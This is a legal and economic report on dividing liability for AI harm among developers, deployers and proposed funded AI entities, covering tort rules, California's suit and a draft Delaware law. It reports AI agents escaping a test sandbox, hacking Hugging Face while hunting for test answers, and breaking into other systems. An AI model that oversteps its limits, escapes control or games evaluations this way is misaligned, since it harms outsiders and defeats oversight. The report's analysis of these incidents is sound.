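# Dividing liability for AI harm between AI systems, deployers and developers

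## What it means to hold an AI system, its deployer or its developer liable

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system causes harm, that duty could fall on its developer (the company that trained the model or built the system) or its deployer (the business or person that put it into use). Some reformers would also let victims sue an AI entity, a legal entity with its own assets that would be liable for what the system did. AI entities remain a proposal, and critics fear that they would make the people behind AI systems less careful.

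The leading example of such harm dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on those models got out of the test environment, reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports an allegation in court that about 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and had got into five customer datasets. According to Reuters reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

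Hugging Face was the obvious claimant, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). Instead, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on the state's behalf in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1-100", whom the state may name later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two theories. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by neglecting safeguards and misleading the public about them. The second is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI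 as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he argues, OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

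California wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. How the court counts violations will matter far more than the rate. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. At one violation per incident and two named defendants, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled users, the penalty would be $5 billion. None of the penalty money would compensate Hugging Face for the break-in. The case is also unusually simple in one respect, because OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents.

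### The parties along the chain

Other incidents already involve more parties. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta has said that one of its models hacked another company because Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for Meta, had misconfigured a test and given the model internet access. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the reservation software and took somebody else's place. The loss was trivial, but the incident involved a developer, a user, a stranger who lost a place, and perhaps one or two intermediary firms.

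Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the usual supply chain. A developer trains a model, another firm adapts it for some purpose, a user puts it to work, and a recipient is affected by the results without having helped produce them. Reed and colleagues call the firm that adapts the model the deployer, while the EU's AI Act uses that word for whoever puts the system to use. This report uses the Act's sense, which is more useful for questions of liability, and calls the adapting firm the "application builder". The report also distinguishes the deployer, often a business, from the individual who types the instruction.

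The developer can test the model, limit what it will do, isolate and monitor experimental versions, and warn customers about known faults. Lawyers at FKKS, a US firm, expect courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer thought hard enough about autonomous operation (FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*). But the developer doesn't know how customers will use the model. The application builder decides which accounts and tools the model can use, how much money it can access, and whether a human must approve irreversible steps. The deployer chooses the job, trains the staff who supervise it, and can decide not to use AI for it. The user frames the task and may check the result.

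The person harmed can usually do nothing to prevent the harm, although a company with servers on the internet can secure them. But in the complaint, California Attorney General Bonta argues that outsiders should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Reed and colleagues conclude that no single party sees the whole system. Some risks arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's, so a rule that places all liability on one party holds it responsible for things it doesn't know about or control. This is a persuasive point about fairness, but it doesn't settle who should pay, because a law can make one party pay first and let it recover the money from the others through prices, contracts or further claims.

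### The rules for sharing a loss

An invented case illustrates the main legal terms. A freight broker runs an AI agent that a developer built. The agent deletes a warehouse's booking records, and the warehouse loses $1 million. Where both firms are liable, the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer and 40% to the broker. The broker has $100,000 in assets.

| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse case |
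|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care | The developer tested the agent as well as anyone could, and must pay anyway |
| Negligence | A duty to pay only if one took less care than the law required | The broker must pay because it let the agent delete records without anyone's approval |
| Several-only liability | Each party pays its own share and no more, even if another party cannot pay | The warehouse gets $600,000 from the developer and $100,000 from the broker, and bears $300,000 itself |
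| Joint and several liability | The victim may collect the whole loss from any liable party, which may then seek repayment from the others | The warehouse collects $1 million from the developer |
| Contribution | A claim by which a party that has paid recovers the others' shares | The developer claims $400,000 from the broker and gets $100,000 |
| Indemnity | A claim, usually under a contract, by which one party recovers some or all of a payment from another | The broker had promised to cover any claim against the developer, which bills it for $1 million and still gets $100,000 |
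| Judgment-proof | Having too few assets to pay the damages one could owe | The broker owes $400,000 and has $100,000 |

The American debate is mainly about whether to apply strict liability or negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that, as the law stands, a court that sees AI as socially useful will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. A plaintiff would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Porcaro proposes that courts apply the existing tort rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, under which having taken care is no defence.

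Members of Congress have proposed both fault-based and strict liability for AI developers. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

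Liability for negligence depends heavily on what the defendant could have foreseen, which changes as incidents occur. OpenAI might argue that nothing like the July break-in had happened before. The next company could hardly argue the same, and Calo expects foreseeability to be much easier to prove "now that it's begun to happen", according to eNCA.

English lawyers have begun to analyse cases with more than one wrongdoer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose legal statements do not bind the courts, published its final statement on AI harm in August 2026. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, summarise an example about a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool injures a patient, the trust is liable to the patient and cannot avoid this by blaming the developer,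 but it can then seek a contribution from the developer.

In a second example, one waste plant has human staff and another is run by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount into a river, and together the discharges take the pollution over a threshold. This illustrates the doctrine of material contribution, which can make wrongdoers liable for harm they caused together, even when a strict test (would the harm have happened without this one party's act?) identifies none of them as the cause. The reasoning is the same whichever plant uses AI.

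### Compensation, deterrence and the price of care

Liability aims to compensate people who are harmed and to deter those who could cause harm. Policies usually pursue both aims, but they can pursue one without the other. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), considers no-fault schemes that pay victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. California's penalties against OpenAI would do roughly the reverse, punishing the company without compensating Hugging Face for its loss. Politicians who favour liability over regulation tend to have deterrence in mind. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build.

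A victim who collects in full from an AI entity's fund is as well off as one who collects from the developer. Any harm from the arrangement would come from its effect on how the developer acted before the accident.

Deterrence needs a standard of care because no firm can remove every risk and some precautions cost more than they are worth. Economists compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents, where expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand gave American negligence law a version of this test, under which a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that a responsible director could not approve an AI agent without a way to limit and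 revoke its authority.

Suppose a company is about to run a risky test, with a 2% chance of a break-in that would cost outsiders $10 million. The expected harm is $200,000. Better isolation costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 0.5%, which lowers the expected harm to $50,000. The company should pay for it, because it prevents $150,000 of expected harm. Adding round-the-clock human monitoring would cost another $60,000 and cut the chance to 0.1%. That would prevent only another $40,000 of expected harm, so by this comparison the company should leave it out, even though some risk remains.

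Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss. The best level of care minimizes the total *x + p(x)L*. In the example, the total is $200,000 with no precautions, $100,000 with isolation, and $120,000 with isolation and the watch.

Under strict liability the company faces this total, since it pays for both its precautions and any harm that still occurs, so its cheapest option is also the best one for everybody. A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. If the court treats isolation as the required standard, a company that installs it spends $50,000 and owes nothing more, while one that skips it can expect to pay $200,000.

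Outsiders bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm under negligence, while the company bears it under strict liability. This affects how many tests a company chooses to run, because under negligence it does not pay for the harm that outsiders can still expect from each careful test.

These results depend on somebody detecting and tracing the harm, somebody suing, the court measuring the loss correctly, and the defendant being able to pay. The Hugging Face incident did not fully meet two of these conditions. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were responsible, and the company they broke into did not sue.

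### What it would take for an AI system to be liable

A defendant needs the legal capacity to be sued, assets from which to pay, and someone who supplies those assets. An ordinary company has all three, because the law treats it as a person, it owns property in its own name, and its shareholders put in money. An AI system has none of them. Because one model can run as thousands of copies at once, a claimant would not know what to sue unless a law specified whether the defendant was the model, a single copy or a registered entity standing behind them. Money that an agent earns today belongs to whoever owns the account. If a statute gave the system a fund, the money would have to come from the developer, the deployer, the customers, or earnings that an owner would otherwise have kept.

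Holding an AI system liable doesn't require believing that it has interests or deserves rights. People accept that a company can be sued without concluding that it has a right to vote or to go on existing. Liability does require some legal powers, because an entity that pays damages must be able to own money and answer a claim in court, but a legislature could grant only those powers.

Liability also differs from blame. Strict liability doesn't require blame, and courts judge even negligence by an external standard of conduct. Ayres and Balkin (2024), two American law professors, argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards and hold the people and companies that use them responsible.

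Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard take a similarly practical view, drawing on medieval English law about animals. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. A city's faulty advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, which poses a low risk and has a clear owner. A system that ranks emergency-room patients is a pit bull, which is more dangerous but still has an owner. Openly shared models that thousands of people copy and modify are foxes, and dangerous systems that no one controls are wolves. Victims of the owned systems already have someone to sue, so the case for giving an AI system its own liability looks strongest, at first sight, for the wolves, although these are also the systems least likely to have anyone paying into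 a fund.

An AI system cannot currently be a defendant in American, EU or English law. In the newest English material, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that an AI tool has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed statutes against legal personhood for AI, and California sued OpenAI's corporate entities without naming the agents as defendants. EU legislation, including the new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, puts duties on the companies and people who make, supply or use AI. Legal personality is otherwise a matter for each member state, and none appears to have extended it to an AI system. Proposals to change the position, including a draft law in Delaware, have not been enacted.

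Firms have tried to blame their AI systems anyway. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but lost in a 2024 decision that Blycha and colleagues cite. California's Assembly Bill 316 has since barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. They can still argue that others share the responsibility, as Independent Tribune points out. If the law recognised an AI entity as a party, a firm might well be able to argue that the entity was partly responsible.

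But an AI system's lack of legal standing can also protect the humans behind it. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston quoted by eNCA, says OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but the law treats an AI agent very differently. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that under English law, an organisation generally cannot be liable for a tool's wrong when the tool is incapable of committing one. The main US hacking statute also requires proof of intent, which is another obstacle to liability. A law that made AI systems capable of legal wrongs might therefore give victims a new way to hold the companies behind them liable, or it might let those companies shift blame onto the systems.

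Suppose a court assigns 30% of the warehouse's $1 million loss to an AI entity. The developer and the broker might now owe $700,000 between them. They might instead remain liable for the full $1 million, with the warehouse also able to collect from the entity's fund. Or they might have paid the $300,000 into the fund themselves. Whether AI liability would make humans less careful depends first on whether the law lets the AI system's share reduce what they would otherwise have paid.

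## The case for holding only people and companies liable

Opponents of AI liability expect any damages assigned to an AI system to reduce what people and companies pay. The strongest form of their argument is that this would lead developers to test less. A developer decides how much to spend on testing by comparing the cost with the damages that testing is likely to save it. If the AI system bears part of those damages, testing saves the developer less money, although it prevents just as much harm. On this view, nothing makes up for the reduced testing, because an AI system takes only the precautions that people have built into it.

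The view took shape in Europe after February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would answer for damage they caused. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised an open letter against the idea because she feared that the Commission would put it into its AI strategy. SIDO Lyon's *AI and Robotics* reproduces her appeal to colleagues. The letter is dated 5 April 2018, and its signatories called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic", as Cuddy reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). It had 156 signatories that May, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), and 257 by 8 June, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018).

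The signatories considered and rejected three models for the new status: a human being, a company and a trust (an arrangement in which one person manages assets for another's benefit). Basing it on a human being might give robots rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. Basing it on a company would ignore the human beings who represent and direct every company, according to a passage quoted in UP' Magazine. The signatories also accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of robots' unpredictability and capacity to learn, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. That complaint is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company without anyone ordering them to. The objection about companies has held up better, since a robot with nobody behind it would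 not fit the company model, however capable it was.

### An AI entity without money

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a fuller case in a 2017 article. Bryson still recommends it to correspondents in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026). The three asked what a victim could collect from a robot. A legislature could make the robot's creator put money into an account, but that money could easily be taken out again, and once the account was empty, nobody could collect the damages the robot owed. Courts have other ways to deal with a human who cannot pay, from an apology to prison, but the three thought these would be useless or unavailable against a machine.

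Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the House of Lords found no rule that allowed this, because the creditors had dealt with the Council and not with the states. Those creditors had at least chosen to do business with the Council and could have asked for guarantees. The warehouse whose records the broker's AI agent deleted made no such choice, and it would bear the AI entity's $300,000 share itself if the entity had no assets and nobody else had to cover it.

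This is mainly an argument about compensation, and a legislature could mostly answer it by requiring a larger fund. The three scholars conceded that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to account.

### A shield for owners

Even if an AI entity were well funded, the people behind it might take less care if it protected them from claims larger than the fund. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, makes this argument in Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018). He starts with who can prevent accidents. Much depends on the driver when a person drives a car, but when an algorithm drives a whole fleet, its manufacturer determines how every car behaves. The manufacturer is then the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, and it may be the only party that can prevent one.

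Wagner thinks an electronic person would protect manufacturers and users the way a company protects its shareholders. Victims would bear the risk of accidents, which "would destroy any incentives to take care". He considers making manufacturers or users pay into a fund or, more efficiently, buy liability insurance for each robot, but they would still owe nothing above the insured amount. Suppose the law requires $1 million of cover and a robot causes a $10 million accident. Victims would go without $9 million, and the manufacturer would have gained nothing from a precaution that reduced the loss to $2 million. Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to cap liability, but he wants legislators to debate a cap openly instead of hiding it in a new kind of legal person.

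Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expected owners to exploit the shield by designing robots for the work that carried the highest legal risk. Courts can sometimes disregard a company's separate status and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. Even Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who defended the economic reasons for the practice, compared it to lightning. It might be rarer still with AI, because a court needs to find somebody behind the veil, and there may be no human directing a robot after its release. In her 2026 post, Bryson adds that giving responsibility to anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would make it "a vector of power for capital". The worry is reasonable, because a firm that can copy a model thousands of times could also create thousands of thinly funded defendants unless the law prevented it.

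Wagner's objection assumes that manufacturers sell robots as closed bundles of hardware and software. If users assemble a robot from separate products or alter its safety features, a victim may be unable to tell which component caused the accident. Wagner would then accept an electronic person as a single defendant. The robot's liability insurer would pay the victim and then have to seek the money from the hardware maker, the programmer or the user. He advised legislators to wait until unbundling became common. AI agents in 2026 often combine one firm's model with another firm's software and a third firm's accounts and tools, so his condition has arguably been met for a large class of AI systems. Even under this arrangement, though, whoever was responsible would still have reason to take care, to the extent that the insurer could identify them and recover the money from them.

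### Blame drawn away from people

An AI defendant might also attract blame that would otherwise fall on humans. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, warns that once the law recognised an AI system, its developers or the companies controlling it could pass blame to it, and would then have less reason to design, test and oversee it properly. This could happen even if the AI entity had money to pay damages and the law did not formally shield developers. A jury dividing fault between a developer and an AI entity has to give each a percentage, and jurors who have heard for two weeks about what the AI "decided" may give the developer a smaller share.

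Some firms would certainly try to shift blame to their AI systems, as Air Canada did when it called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". But the airline lost, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded with such a defence when it reviewed the subject in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). These failures show little about what would happen if the chatbot really were a separate legal entity. Experiments can test whether people blame a human less when they can also blame a machine.

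The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual places obligations on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself, even when the weapon selects its own targets. Those obligations may become more demanding as the weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated.

### The sliding scale

Some legal scholars would let an AI system's legal status grow with its abilities. Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, analyses this approach in her chapter *Legal Personhood and AI* (2024). Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and a court can grant a large or small bundle. Banteka says the prevailing view is that an AI system should get a larger bundle if it shows more autonomy, awareness or intention. She objects that this would shield developers, users and companies from liability for the systems that act most independently.

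*Examining Batenka's [sic] Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with an attack on a power grid. Under the prevailing view, a developer would be liable if a user took down the local grid by following its model's instructions. If a more autonomous model took down the grid by itself, the developer would be shielded from liability. The post points out that developers would then have a reason to hold back their less autonomous models and less reason to test the more autonomous ones.

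Giving an AI entity part of the liability could change which product a developer releases, as in this example with invented figures. The developer can release either a limited agent or a more capable one that earns more but causes more harm. When an AI entity takes half the liability, victims bear that half because the entity is assumed to have no money.

| | Limited agent | Capable agent |
|---|---|---|
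| Earnings before damages | $3 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Developer's return if it pays for all harm | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Developer's return if an AI entity takes half the liability for the capable agent only | $2.5 million | $3 million |
| Developer's return if an AI entity takes half the liability for the limited agent only | $2.75 million | $2 million |

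When the developer pays for all the harm, it releases the limited agent, which is also better for society. If only the more capable agent comes with a liability shield, that agent becomes $500,000 more profitable than the limited one, even though it is $500,000 worse once the victims' losses are counted.

Banteka would invert the scale, so that more autonomous systems get fewer rights and duties. The last row of the table shows that this restores the right choice of product. But if less autonomous systems still provide a partial shield, developers may skip worthwhile precautions. For example, a $200,000 precaution might halve the limited agent's expected harm, preventing $250,000 of it. A developer that pays for all the harm would take the precaution, but one that pays for half would save only $125,000 and would leave it out. If the aim is to keep developers careful, giving neither system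 a shield works better than either scale.

The LessWrong post praises the inverted scale but finds gaps in it. The developer may be bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI system. A model that has escaped its developer's control might even take more risks because the developer would have to pay for them. The author also objects that an AI system capable of joy and suffering could never gain legal protection. Any rule that makes only people and companies liable has the same problem with missing developers, because it needs a person or company that can pay. No court has adopted either version of the scale, so the prediction that an escaped model might take more risks is untested.

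### Who would pay instead

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which the European Commission set up as an independent body, argues in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that lawmakers can deal with AI harm without creating a new legal person. It concludes that the harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies". The claim that a new legal person is unnecessary is more modest than Wagner's claim that one would be harmful.

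The experts proposed strict liability for whoever operates a technology that may typically cause significant harm, such as a robot in a public space. If one firm uses the system and another continuously supplies and updates it, the firm with more control over the risk should be strictly liable. Producers should be strictly liable for defects, including those caused by later updates under their control. If several firms jointly supply a system and the victim can't tell whose component failed, the victim should be able to recover the whole loss from any of them. This would give victims much of the benefit that Wagner's single defendant was supposed to provide.

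The group also thought that a business that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable as it would have been for the helper. A legislature could therefore close the gap between an employer's liability for its staff and its liability for AI agents by writing this rule into law, without making AI systems legally capable of committing a wrong. To compensate victims when operators could not pay, the experts suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

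The weak point is that legislators have to pass such rules. According to Baeyaert, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, after member states failed to agree and companies objected. He also notes that existing doctrines often depend on a clear chain of causation and a defendant whom the victim can identify. The expert group has a good answer for cases with too many possible defendants, but offers little beyond the funds for systems that nobody controls.

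### Laws that take this side

California has gone furthest in stopping defendants from blaming AI, through Assembly Bill 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

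The law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, covers any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff. These defendants may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would exclude all evidence about the AI system. The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify this, and the final text lets defendants present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, as well as evidence on the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

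Those last words currently allow a developer to argue that a deployer was partly at fault, or the reverse. If California later created AI entities, a defendant could argue that one of them was an "other entity" and shared the blame. A court might decide that this was the forbidden defence in another form, but the text is unclear. A legislature that wanted to create AI entities and keep humans fully liable would be wise to amend the section.

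Other states have passed laws against legal personhood itself. Idaho acted first with House Bill 647, which provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. Utah's 2024 statute prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and a long list of other things. North Dakota excludes AI from its legal definition of a person.

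These bans prevent courts from treating an AI system as a defendant, but they do not settle which person or company should pay. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticises the reasoning behind such laws, arguing that legislators who deny AI systems legal personhood because they are not genetically human cannot explain why companies have long had it.

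### The comparison with companies

The best reply to Wagner and Bryson is that the law already lets people limit their losses by acting through a company, and most countries accept some unpaid victims in exchange for easier investment. A developer could already put a risky AI agent into a thinly funded subsidiary. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, goes further, arguing that American statutes on limited liability companies (LLCs) already let software own property and make contracts through such a company. If he is right, there is an obvious way around the state bans on AI personhood, and critics of AI entities need to explain what additional protection from liability the new legal form would create.

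*Property/Personhood and AI* (2024), a chapter in the same Cambridge handbook as Banteka's, argues that AI systems don't need a separate pool of assets in the same way companies do, and that giving them one may encourage carelessness. Companies need the separation partly so that investors can put in money without risking everything else they own. Companies also come with rules about who governs them, and an AI entity would need equivalents. The chapter argues persuasively that the benefits of limited liability may not carry over to AI systems, but it does less to show that an AI entity would be more dangerous than the subsidiary a developer can already set up.

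Limited liability is also narrower than the comparison with companies suggests. It generally protects shareholders from the company's debts, but it doesn't excuse a developer's own negligence in building or releasing an agent, even if a subsidiary owns the agent. An AI entity would protect the developer further only if the law substituted the entity's liability for the developer's.

The case against AI liability therefore depends on showing that the AI system's share would replace human liability, not just add another source of payment. The company in the earlier example could spend $50,000 to isolate a risky test and prevent $150,000 of expected harm. If an AI entity took over 30% of the company's liability, isolation would still save the company $105,000 in expected liability, more than it costs. The company would skip isolation only if the entity took over more than two-thirds, but it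 would skip a $120,000 precaution against the same harm once the entity's share passed 20%. As the entity's share grew, the company would thus drop the more expensive precautions first, and Wagner's claim that all incentive would disappear holds only if the entity takes over all the liability. If the company remained liable for the full loss and the entity only gave victims another source of payment, each precaution would still save the company $150,000.

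The worry about empty funds weakens in the same way, because a victim who can collect everything from a solvent developer loses nothing when the AI entity runs out of money. The worry about blame is harder to remove by statute. Legislators can prevent an AI entity's fault from reducing the developer's share, but under a negligence rule a jury must still decide whether the developer was careless at all, and it may decide differently when there is another party to blame.

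## The case for a funded legal entity that answers for an AI system

Supporters of AI entities start with the victim, who has to find someone to sue, prove a claim and collect the money. Any of these steps can fail when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user have all shaped the same system. Supporters therefore propose a registered company that is liable for what the AI agent does and holds money its owner must put in beforehand. The victim would have one defendant with a known address, and a fund to collect from. Bryson and her co-authors objected to a robot whose account its owner could empty, so whether the proposal meets their objection depends largely on how much money the law requires and how easily the owner can withdraw it.

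### The European Parliament's package

The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, which prompted the open letter against electronic persons, asked the Commission to consider six measures when it assessed future legislation on robots. The first would require producers or owners to buy insurance, as with cars. The second was a fund for people whose losses no policy covered. The third would limit the liability of any manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance. The fourth was to decide whether to have one fund for all autonomous robots or one for each category, and whether to collect a single payment or regular ones. The fifth was a public register in which anyone could look up a robot's number and find out who had paid into its fund and what limits on liability applied. The sixth, a long-term possibility, was electronic personality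 for the most sophisticated robots.

The insurance and the funds could work without the electronic person, just as insurers pay for car accidents although no car is a legal person. The Parliament also accepted that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible. In October 2020 it dropped electronic personality in a second resolution, which found no need to make AI systems legal persons. But the exchange in the Parliament's third measure, in which an owner supplies money in return for limited liability, has since reappeared in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

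### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

In July 2025 Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution to develop an AI "sandbox" (Delaware News, 2025), a programme in which firms test products under official supervision while the state suspends some of its rules. The draft bill that followed, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2 June 2026), would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

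The Delaware bill is still a draft. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced it in the legislature, and Clark (2026), in *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies, but Who Is Liable*, still described it as a proposal on 1 December. A state representative who worked on it told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

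An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, and an AI agent manages it. The company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The agent has none of these powers by itself, so a victim would sue the company. An AIC can do any lawful business except banking.

During the trial, only companies and other organisations formed in Delaware could apply, so an individual who wanted an AIC would first have to set up a company to own it. A victim who got past the AIC's liability shield would reach that company, whose owners are also shielded. An AIC cannot own another AIC, which at least prevents longer chains.

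The sandbox would last 30 months, and each firm would have to finish its test within 24. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court would vet applicants and could exempt them from particular state rules, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The draft provides that a participant "is not immune from civil damages" for its own acts or omissions in the programme. The participant is the AIC's member, meaning its owner, so this clause preserves claims against the owner as well as the AIC, but it does not make the owner pay for everything the AIC does.

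### The money behind the company

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which means meeting five requirements. It must be able to continue as a going concern, have enough capital for its businesses, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones (debts that may or may not arise), by more than a minimum capital amount. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or in securities it can quickly turn into cash. The minimum will probably matter more to victims than anything else in the bill, but the draft contains no figure and no method for choosing one. Delaware's Secretary of State would set the amount.

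The member must put in enough money at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls short. The member may not take money out if that would leave the AIC with too little, and must return the excess if it knowingly receives such a payment. These rules are a fair answer to Bryson's worry about emptied accounts, at least while the AIC is operating. However, the draft has no counterpart to the European Parliament's first measure, because an AIC may buy insurance but doesn't have to.

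Suppose the freight broker from the earlier example were richer and ran its booking agent through an AIC. The Secretary of State has set the minimum at $250,000. The AIC has $600,000 in cash and owes suppliers $300,000, which leaves $300,000, so it meets the minimum. Then the agent gets into the warehouse's system and deletes its records, and the AIC owes the warehouse $1 million. If the warehouse and the suppliers share the $600,000 in proportion to their claims, the warehouse collects about $460,000 and is left about $540,000 short.

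The duty to add capital might change this result. With debts of $1.3 million, the AIC would need more than $1.55 million in assets to meet the test again. Read literally, the draft would make the broker add more than $950,000, and it lets any creditor of the AIC enforce that duty. The warehouse would then recover everything if the broker had the money and the court counted an accident victim as a creditor.

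But another clause protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" when that liability would arise only from its membership. A court would have to reconcile this general shield with the member's specific duty to add capital. It could treat the duty as an exception to the shield, or decide that the duty covers ordinary shortfalls but not a judgment larger than the member ever agreed to risk. The member might also dissolve the AIC straight after the accident and argue that there was no longer an entity to keep funded.

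The difference affects the broker's incentive to take care as well as the compensation available. On the first reading, the broker could lose as much as if it had run the agent itself, so it has the same reason to prevent the accident. On the second, it could lose only the $300,000 that the AIC had left after its debts. The drafters could settle this in one sentence, and should do so before anyone introduces the bill.

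### Whom a stranger could sue

The draft allows a firm to test its AI agent only with a "counterparty", meaning an organisation that does business with the AIC. Individuals don't count as counterparties, so consumers could not be direct customers during the trial. Before doing business with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose that the AIC is part of a temporary test, that the state doesn't endorse it, that a liability shield applies, and where to complain. The counterparty can therefore refuse to deal, charge more or ask the member for a guarantee.

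A stranger such as the warehouse gets none of this. Applicants must describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but when deciding whether to approve an application, the committee considers only whether a counterparty would be safe if the test failed. The rule about counterparties limits whom the agent may trade with, but it cannot stop the agent from breaking into a stranger's systems, as OpenAI's agents did. If the AIC's agent broke into the warehouse's systems, the possible claims would be as follows.

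| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | None, because only the company can be a defendant | |
| The AIC | Its manager, the agent, caused the harm | The AIC may run out of money |
| The member, for what the AIC did | Fraud, a "willful violation of law" or business outside the AIC's stated purpose | The warehouse must prove one of these |
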